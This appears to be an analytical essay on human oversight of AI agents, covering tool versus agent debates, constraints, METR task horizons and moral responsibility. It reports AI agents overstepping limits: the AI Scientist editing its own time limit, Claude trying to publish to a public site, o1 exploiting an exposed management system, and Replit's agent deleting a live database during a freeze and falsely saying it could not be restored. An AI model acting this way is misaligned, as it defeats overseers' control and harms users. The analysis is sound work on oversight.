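**Steering** happens before the agent starts, when the user sets limits and gives instructions. The lab argued about how detailed these instructions should be. With a short prompt, the agent had to guess more of the method and did slightly worse. A long prompt cost more to run and could leave the agent little of the method to work out. A user with an ordinary task faces a similar choice, because if she spells out every step, she has done much of the work she wanted to delegate.

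These examples come from specialists whose job was to test agents, and who mostly examined the results afterwards. An office worker with a deadline has less expertise and less time, so she would probably miss the single fly. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give supervisors the time, training and authority to stop an agent, since otherwise a supervisor may be blamed for failures she had no real chance to prevent.

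### Does oversight wear people out?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate tasks get less practice at them, so they become worse at judging the results. They also get tired of reviewing long records and start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

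The paper adds a problem that Bainbridge's chemical plants didn't have. Developers may use people's approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired people approve any summary that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favor agents that write such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and doesn't show that it happens.

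The evidence for the main claim is also mixed. Some of it is people's own reports that they find supervision dull, and some concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The Polish colonoscopy study fits the claim about skills, but those doctors were still doing the examinations themselves. Supervision may not be the cause of the lost skills. A driving instructor spends all day watching other people drive and doesn't forget how to drive, presumably because she also drives herself.

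That would support one of the paper's own remedies, which is for people to do the task regularly without AI. Others include:

- having the supervisor write down her own decision before she sees the agent's
- planting known errors in the agent's work to find out whether she catches them
- moving people between tasks and making them take breaks
- giving the job of approval to someone who doesn't benefit from a yes

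These measures have drawbacks. Recording how long a worker spends on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the record to judge their performance. Initial evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce overreliance.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The evidence from Claude Code is mixed. Experienced users interrupt more often, which looks like adaptation, but the testers got steadily worse within a single session.

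A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface helps someone who has been approving requests for six hours. A third objection is that better training will make agents trustworthy enough to work without supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet.

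### The case against fully autonomous agents

If people supervise agents poorly, one response is to limit what developers build. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text for the program to display. At the second, it chooses between two paths; at the third, it selects a function and its inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and the paper lists the system alone as being in control.

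The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each step up this scale transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The underlying models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and these faults do more harm when the system controls more. A wrong fact in a paragraph can become a wrong choice of tool, and then a chain of wrong actions.
3. A system that is completely free to write and run code could override human control.
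4. Semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

The first two premises show that risk rises with autonomy, but the benefits can rise too. The paper accepts, for instance, that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance. Ruling out the top level altogether therefore requires the third premise, because a mistake is much worse if nobody can stop the system making it.

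The paper uses "fully autonomous" to describe systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints." Claude Code writes and runs code, but it isn't fully autonomous in this sense as long as its constraints hold. An agent at Feng's level 5, where the user only watches, could also fall short of full autonomy if it worked on a sealed computer, because the computer would still limit what the agent could do.

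### Constraints in place of approvals

This suggests, in reply to the 2025 paper, that people can keep control by setting limits in advance, without approving each step. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. Permissions determine which files, accounts and services the agent may use. Reversibility means that someone can undo what the agent did, for example by restoring yesterday's version of a file.

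For the passenger bound for Vienna, the limits could be a payment card with a €400 cap, access to airline websites only, and a rule that the program must choose tickets he can cancel within 24 hours. These would protect him even when he was asleep or tired after 50 requests. Many developers want similar safeguards. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Feng and colleagues think that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, or where a user's involvement would make the results worse.

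Each kind of limit has gaps. A sandbox is safest when it is closed, but an agent without internet access can't book a flight. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if people have configured it correctly, so the burden moves from the person who approves actions to the person who sets up the sandbox.

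An agent can also respect its permissions and still exceed its task. An assistant with permission to send email could write to a customer about a refund nobody had agreed to. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents also tend to look for another route when something blocks them, which is useful when a website is down but worrying when the obstacle is there for a reason. Passi and Singh report that during tests of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit and the system tried to edit the code to extend it. At Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. Cases like these are a good reason to test whether an agent's limits hold before relying on them in place of approval.

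A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but an email can't be taken back once a client has read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is reversible. A supervisor could then let the agent edit drafts freely and focus on its requests to send them.

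## Can a very capable AI remain a tool?

An agent without access to email can't send a message to the wrong client. Some researchers would apply the same principle to AI of any capability: the system would work out a course of action and leave people to decide whether to take it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). SI was a nonprofit concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky described as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.

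### Karnofsky's map service

SI hoped to design an AGI's goals to fit human values before anyone switched it on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He had no rigorous argument for the figure, but he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

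He modeled his alternative on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick her, because it isn't trying to maximize anything. He described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** (1) Calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. (2) Show the user that action, its likely consequences and other actions that score well.
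- **Agent:** (1) Make the same calculation. (2) Carry out the action.

The tool and the agent differ only in the second step, as with the route planner and the delivery robot. Karnofsky thought programmers could choose the tool version for nearly all modern software, and he expected the same of AGI. People could even use a tool AGI to study how to build a safe agent.

Karnofsky anticipated three objections. One came from people who expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, which they thought would make it an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, and the result would be a better tool. Another objection was that good advice requires collecting data, which is itself an action. He would have the program recommend what data to collect, and let it collect more on its own as it proved reliable.

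The third objection was that people would build agents anyway, to overtake their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This leaves out the more ordinary motive of convenience. The passenger who left a program to book his flight overnight did it so he could go to bed.

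### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SI, replied later in 2012 that a tool AGI sounds safe mainly because people describe it in English. Programmers would have to turn "show the user the best plan" into mathematics. A general planner would need to work out what its user wants, predict the effects of actions on the world, find good plans among too many to check one by one, and explain them. Yudkowsky thought most of this work and most of the ways it could go wrong would be the same for an agent.

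Explaining an AI's recommendations to people is a serious problem by itself. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible lines of play. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

Programmers also need a way to score explanations. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The AI does harm just by displaying text, which Russell and Norvig count as an action.

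An AI system that only gives advice can still manipulate its user if it chooses the advice for its effect on her. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests judging a plan by what would happen *if* the user carried it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plan A is worth 10 points if she follows it, plan B is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. An honest description of A would persuade her with probability 0.3, and an exaggerated description of B with probability 0.9. A program that maximizes the effect of its advice compares 10 × 0.3 = 3 with 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and exaggerates plan B. A program that follows Drexler's suggestion recommends plan A and leaves the decision to her. Drexler warns that competition may still favor systems with more appealing messages.

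Honest advice can be dangerous too. An AI asked how to prevent human suffering might list two options, killing everyone and curing every disease. Nobody would pick the first, but *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, warns about plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without anyone's approval. People notice the programs that offer them choices and forget the rest. He was right, but his examples are narrow programs that engineers can test thoroughly. Shneiderman accepts automatic airbags because they are also narrow and testable.

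### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares tools with three other forms that a very capable AI could take. *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for a reading group, describes an oracle as a system that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term. An oracle would name the best flight to Vienna, a genie would book it and stop, and a sovereign might manage someone's travel for years.

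An oracle could be a tool without goals, or an agent whose only permitted action is answering questions. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* examines how dangerous an oracle would be and whether confining it would help.

Bostrom considers an AI a tool if its designers didn't intend it to pursue goals, while Shneiderman requires that a person direct it. The reading group's summary describes a hypothetical AI that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into popular books, without optimizing for any particular outcome. It would be a tool in Bostrom's sense but hardly a supertool, since nobody directs it from day to day.

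Bostrom thinks it is less obvious than one might expect that oracles are the safest of the three and sovereigns the most dangerous. Even an oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever asks the questions, while a sovereign might depend less on a single person. The forms can also stand in for one another. A person can ask a genie for a blueprint, or carry out an oracle's instructions one at a time.

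A genie could also describe what it is about to do and wait for approval. According to the summary, this preview must leave out a great deal. It helps only if the AI includes the details that would bother the user, and an AI that is wrong about her values may fail to identify them. When booking a flight, she needs to check only the price, times, and terms for changes and refunds, but she may not know what to ask about a plan to reorganize a country's hospitals.

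### Can a search be dangerous before anyone acts?

Karnofsky's tool is supposed to be safe because a person decides what happens after the calculation. Bostrom argues that the calculation itself could be dangerous if it involves a powerful search for plans.

One danger is that the search finds a solution that fits the request but that nobody intended. Bostrom describes an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits to produce a regular oscillating signal. One circuit succeeded by working as a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. This did no harm, but a more powerful search could find unintended solutions that are harder to recognize.

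A second danger is that a very capable program might plan the search itself. More computing power would help it find better plans, so it might look for ways to get more, and would then be acting before it had displayed anything. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might also recommend using it as an agent, because the best plan uses its owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources.

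Neither danger applies to every powerful search. Google Maps considers a huge number of routes, but all of them consist of roads. The second danger arises only if the search can also affect something outside its own calculation. Developers can try to prevent this, but they have to know about every connection between the search and the outside world. In the circuit experiment, nobody had thought of the computers across the room as part of the equipment.

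### Why tools might turn into agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons. The first is economic, since an agent can act faster and more cheaply without a person. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, better software can at most double its speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

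Suppose software takes 50 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes 10 minutes to review it. If the software becomes ten times faster, the whole job drops from 60 minutes to 15. Skipping the review would originally have saved a sixth of the time, but now it would save two thirds. As the software improves, the review seems like a bigger delay, even though it still takes 10 minutes.

People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, by around 2007 players were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click. It is easy to tell when people have stopped helping in chess because the winner is undisputed.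 It is harder with a holiday or a hiring decision, where the person may know something the software doesn't.

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that chooses its own actions can decide which data to learn from, how long to spend on a problem and when to look something up. Similarly, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop earlier than they could in a trial of fixed size. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always limit itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and much of Karnofsky's worry is that it may not have.

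Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include attention, a mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. Language models use attention even to finish a sentence, so on this account text completion already benefits from agency. But a tool can make many such internal choices and still leave every action in the outside world to people. Gwern's argument is stronger for experiments, where waiting for someone to approve each one would slow learning.

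### How long a task can AI complete?

AI agents have spread since 2025, as Gwern's first reason would predict. METR's measurements suggest why delegation has become more attractive. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives these figures:

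| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

In the same data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

If a program can do only three or four minutes of work, a person loses little by choosing each next step herself. But if she supervised a five-hour task in pieces that size, she would have to step in about 90 times.

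The measurements have several limits. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so someone still has to check which ones it failed. METR's tasks are largely software work with clear criteria for success, which many office jobs lack.

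The figures therefore show that people can delegate longer tasks, but not that they get better results by being less involved. Tools haven't disappeared either, since most of the "agents" that Shome and colleagues reviewed didn't offer automation.

The evidence for Gwern's second reason is less direct. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, which involves no choice of action. But developers have since added a lot of training in which models attempt problems and receive rewards for success. Horizons grew faster in the same period. This fits Gwern's argument, but METR's figures don't show how much of the faster growth came from this training and how much from larger models or better surrounding programs.

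*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws a stronger conclusion from such training. It argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. It adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. If the claim about training is right, developers may need to change what they build rather than just remove the "book" button from a finished model, because the model could still pursue goals through its advice.

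### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler, an engineer who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would allow AI to become superhuman at almost everything, but wouldn't put all those abilities into one agent. He describes a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One of those tasks is to develop new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and the task is over. It might translate better with more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any human has, but it would have no reason to plan beyond the task. He also separates the development of AI from its use. A translation program doesn't need a way to improve itself, so developers can test it thoroughly before release and know that it won't change afterward.

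Drexler therefore withholds only open-ended goals and self-modification. Some of his services are agents, but with bounded tasks. He also partly answers Gwern. Traders and armies may gain a lot by letting AI make split-second tactical decisions. Strategic decisions are slower and more important, and people can evaluate advice about them, so there is much less reason to hand them over to AI. This argument is persuasive for decisions such as whether to go to war, but it applies less well to booking travel, which people hand over because they find it dull.

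The proposal would fail if individually safe services together began to behave like an agent with goals nobody had chosen. Drexler says there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and he wants more research on how to prevent such behavior. People could also use the services to build a dangerous agent, perhaps one that makes as much money as possible.

Language models have made Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of specialized services less natural. A single model can translate, write code and plan a trip, and a fairly short program can turn it into a general agent. Drexler has since acknowledged that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

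### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

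Both parts would take uncertainty into account. To estimate how likely an answer is, the system would consider what each theory implies and weight it by the theory's probability:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(answer if that theory is true)

Suppose the system has two theories about a new drug. The first has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. The second has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 40 per cent risk. A program that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. Scientist AI would report (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.127, or almost 13 per cent.

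Bengio and his colleagues also want to use such estimates to restrain AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, the rule would block an agent from giving this drug to a patient, but it would allow the action if the estimate came from the more likely theory alone.

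Scientist AI would know a great deal but have no goals of its own in the world, and no lasting memory with which to pursue a plan from one question to the next. One sign of failure would be answers that sacrificed accuracy to promote some outcome. This is hard to rule out with forecasts, because a forecast that a bank will collapse can lead customers to withdraw their money and so help cause the collapse. Training that rewarded correct forecasts without accounting for this effect could favor self-fulfilling ones.

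People could also turn the system into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, having another program carry out that action, reporting the result and asking again. The design therefore also needs restrictions on its use. The paper is a research plan, and it remains hard to train a system to give accurate probabilities on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Aguirre's three properties

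Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should not build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would still allow powerful systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls Tool AI. A self-driving car would be acceptable because it is autonomous but can only drive. So would a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist.

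In Aguirre's proposal, developers withhold at least one of the three properties. It would fail if someone combined all three, which could easily happen by accident or for profit, since running a general model in a loop adds autonomy with little extra work. Aguirre therefore proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and stricter rules and liability for systems that come close to combining the three, rather than relying on developers' restraint.

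His approach has a clearer target than a general objection to agents, and it allows many of the products people want. But all three properties are matters of degree, so somebody has to decide how much of each to allow. The AI agents on sale in 2026 already have a fair amount of each, so a limit might require companies to give up products they already sell. That would be harder to enforce than a ban on something nobody has built.

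### Does control depend on deployment?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that safety depends mainly on what kind of AI people build. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change things in the world. An organization decides how much power to give a system and can increase that power gradually as the system proves reliable.

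Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a persuasive email to show why they look for safeguards outside the model. The same text could be honest marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, and a model given only the request may be unable to distinguish the two. An email filter that checks the sender and the links is more likely to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out many options between approving every action and giving up control, including audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdown. They expect businesses to use them because unreliable systems are expensive, and they want regulation where that incentive is too weak.

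This fits the Vienna booking well. With a payment card capped at €400, the overnight program can't spend €4,000, however capable its model is.

But these controls only work if the system can't get around them, and a more capable system may be able to. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a case from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The model was given a hacking exercise, but the computer it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a management system that the testers had accidentally left accessible, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read off the answer.

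Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary configuration mistake, which the testers could fix, and that developers can use AI to find such mistakes first. Both points are fair, but a stronger model may find a mistake that its developers and their software missed, and it may do so in training or internal testing, before the controls planned for the finished product are in place. Capability then affects how much control people have, even if they deploy the new model exactly as they deployed the old one, so they need to retest a sandbox that held the old model.

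## Who is morally responsible for what an AI system does?

Suppose an AI system escapes a sandbox that held the previous model and deletes a customer's files. The customer will probably want someone to explain what happened and put it right. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if others can rightly ask her to answer for it and blame or praise her for it. If the system is a tool, the people who made it or used it are the obvious candidates for responsibility. If it is an agent, people may wonder whether the system deserves some of the blame, or whether anyone does.

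Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts, or was at least in a position to know them. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a bottle the manufacturer mislabeled lacks knowledge, so neither deserves blame. The driver would deserve it if she had ignored a letter telling her to get the brakes repaired. People can be responsible for a loss of control that they could have prevented, and much of the argument about AI depends on this exception.

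### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with machines that fit these conditions well. A manufacturer tells the user how a device will behave, and from then on the user controls it. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

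A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits less well. Matthias imagines an office elevator that learns by trial and error how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. The argument goes roughly as follows:

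1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules for acting while it is in use.
3. The manufacturer therefore can't predict or control what the machine will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator often can't either, because the machine works too fast for her to supervise or has information that she lacks.
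5. The machine itself can't be responsible.
6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do, although it seems that somebody should be.

Matthias says little about the fifth premise. Köhler (2020) restates the argument in *Instrumental Robots* to answer it. Like most philosophers who write about this, Köhler assumes that current AI lacks some of the capacities that responsibility requires, which animals and young children also lack.

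The second premise doesn't quite describe today's language models, whose internal numbers normally stay the same after training. But their developers didn't write the rules for choosing an action either, and the choice depends on the text the model has received. Nobody at the company that made the second passenger's booking program could have predicted that it would send him through Frankfurt. The third premise therefore still holds, for a slightly different reason.

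Matthias thinks people won't give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He concludes that moral practice and the law will have to change.

### Does unpredictability excuse anyone?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone is a poor excuse. Someone who chooses to use equipment that behaves at random and that she knows is dangerous can be responsible for the harm it does, because she knew it might hurt somebody, even if she couldn't have known whom or when.

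Matthias considers something similar in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator will make no errors, so it doesn't help to assign responsibility. That seems right about the executive's half hour on the 34th floor. But the figure helps to show whether installing the elevator was reasonable. A hospital that knew about the other 3 per cent would be negligent if it gave its staff no way to override the software. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings.

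This moves the blame from the outcome to the decision to take a risk, which raises a problem about luck. Nyholm describes an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin about self-driving cars. If thousands of owners take the same small risk and one of their cars kills somebody, blaming only that car's owner means blaming him for bad luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would instead make all the owners share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

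Insurance can pay a hospital bill, but it doesn't give a grieving family anyone to punish. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap." Some of these gaps may not need filling. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost when a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth falls into a hole during a sandstorm. People accept this about some accidents on Earth too. They will probably find it harder to accept if the accidents become common and companies profit from selling the machines.

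### Keeping people responsible

Other philosophers hold people responsible for a machine's behavior. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argues that people design, own and operate robots, and determine a robot's behavior even if they only decide how it will learn. Margaret Boden and colleagues take a similar view in *Principles of Robotics*, a set of rules from a 2010 meeting of UK researchers. One rule is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, much as they can use a license plate to find a car's owner.

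These rules are consistent with Shneiderman's view that a computer can't take over a person's responsibility, but they don't settle which person should be held responsible. Hundreds of people may have worked on an AI agent, and its user may have been using it for only ten minutes.

Nyholm looks for an answer in how people supervise the system. He accepts that a self-driving car is an agent, since it pursues a goal, adjusts to the traffic and follows rules. But it does this under the authority of people who can stop it or take over. It also can't understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it, as he requires of a responsible agent. He therefore treats the car and the people around it as collaborators, with the people in charge. As long as these people can control and update the system, even indirectly, the task is to work out which of them are most responsible.

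He illustrates the difficulty with two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility." When a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, the company said that the customer was "always in control and responsible." Both companies promised to improve their software or sensors, which suggests that both had some control, despite what Tesla said about the customer.

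Köhler accepts that such systems are supervised agents but denies that they act together with their users, because current AI probably lacks the capacities that collaboration requires. He compares them to animals that people use for a purpose. A farmer who sends a dog to round up sheep is using an agent as an instrument, and he is responsible for what he does with it. So a system can be both an agent and a tool, and calling it an agent doesn't by itself excuse anyone. The comparison works best for users who have experience with the system, since a farmer usually knows his dog well. Someone who has just installed an AI agent may have no idea what it does when a website rejects her password.

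Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms, such as asking for an explanation, demanding amends or judging someone's character, and that if one is unsuitable, another may fit. Perhaps nobody deserves anger over the elevator, but the manufacturer can still explain the delay and adjust the software. Tigard is right that blame isn't the only response to harm, but his argument doesn't fully answer Matthias, because a family could receive a complete explanation of a fatal accident and still reasonably ask whether anyone was at fault.

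### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what would give people real control over an autonomous system, even when nobody directs each step. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

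For example, the passenger who went to bed wants to reach Vienna by noon, but he has good reasons not to spend his rent money on a ticket. If the program pays €900 without taking this into account, it fails the tracking condition. If he thought the program could only search for flights, and nobody at the company had considered what it might spend, it fails the tracing condition too.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each step, so the passenger can meaningfully control the program while he is asleep. The conditions don't guarantee that somebody is responsible, because a system can fail them. But a company that can't name anyone who understands its agent has a good reason not to release it. If the company releases it anyway, the people who made that decision are responsible for taking the risk.

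### Moral agents without responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that software can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which an observer describes it. An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can do moral good or harm, even if it has no mind or feelings.

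Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for an action if it is the source of that action, and responsible only if it has the kind of intentions that make praise or blame appropriate. A rescue dog that finds a survivor under the rubble has done something good, though it may have thought it was playing a game. Similarly, people can trace harm to a piece of software and then modify, disconnect or delete it without blaming it.

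This allows people to deal with harmful software before they have found a guilty person, and even if there isn't one. But people can also scrap a car with bad brakes without calling it a moral agent. "Accountable" is also misleading, because it normally suggests someone who can explain herself and make amends. A company might announce that it had deleted the agent that caused the damage, while thousands of copies of the same model kept working for other customers.

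### The moral crumple zone

Calling AI a tool has the opposite danger. It suggests that the user is responsible, which is fair only if she had real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

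One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about a problem with clogged pipes and had kept the plant running. Many newspapers blamed "human error," meaning the operators' errors and not the designers'.

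The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 is more like today's AI agents. It was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency, when it hit her as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Uber's software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. A few days later, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

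The safety driver was partly at fault, since she was looking down just before the crash and may have been watching a television program. But Uber gave her a job that Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests few people can do well for hours. Elish's argument is strongest as the claim that an operator can be at fault and still receive far more of the blame than her share of the control justifies.

Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The machine's display showed that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. They could notice the fault only when patients reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators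 are more likely to be blamed when an accident is publicized immediately, before anyone has worked out the causes.

Shneiderman could correctly reply that, by his definition, a system that gives people responsibility without control isn't a supertool. But companies choose how to describe their systems, and Tesla's statement shows how easily a company can claim that its customer was in control.

### The Replit agent and the deleted database

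The company Replit has an AI agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it and posting about his progress. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze," when it wasn't supposed to change anything. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion was discovered on the ninth day of the experiment.

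When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when some queries returned no results. It called this a "catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work. This confession, which many headlines repeated, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a sentence about panic without having panicked. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, show that he did.

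Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and an investigation.

Replit was both the developer that built the agent and the operator that ran the platform and determined what the agent could access. Lemkin was the user. All the accounts above predate the case, so the table applies them to it.

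| Account | Replit as developer | Replit as operator | Lemkin as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Not for this deletion if it was unforeseeable, but perhaps for poor warnings | Same as for the developer | No, because the agent ignored his instructions |
| Bryson; Boden and colleagues | Yes, for what it built | Yes, for how it ran the agent | Possibly, for how he used it |
| Nyholm | Yes, because it could update the agent | Yes, because it could restrict the agent | Partly, because he was supervising |
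| Köhler | Yes, for supplying a risky instrument | Yes, for letting it reach live data | Only as far as he knew the risk |
| Tigard | Should explain and correct the fault | Should repair the damage | Can explain why he used live data |
| Tracking and tracing | Built an agent that failed to respond to the freeze | Probably the best place to trace the failure to | Probably not, because he didn't know what the agent might do |
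| Floridi and Sanders | May be to blame, although the agent was the source of the harm | Same as for the developer | Same as for the developer |

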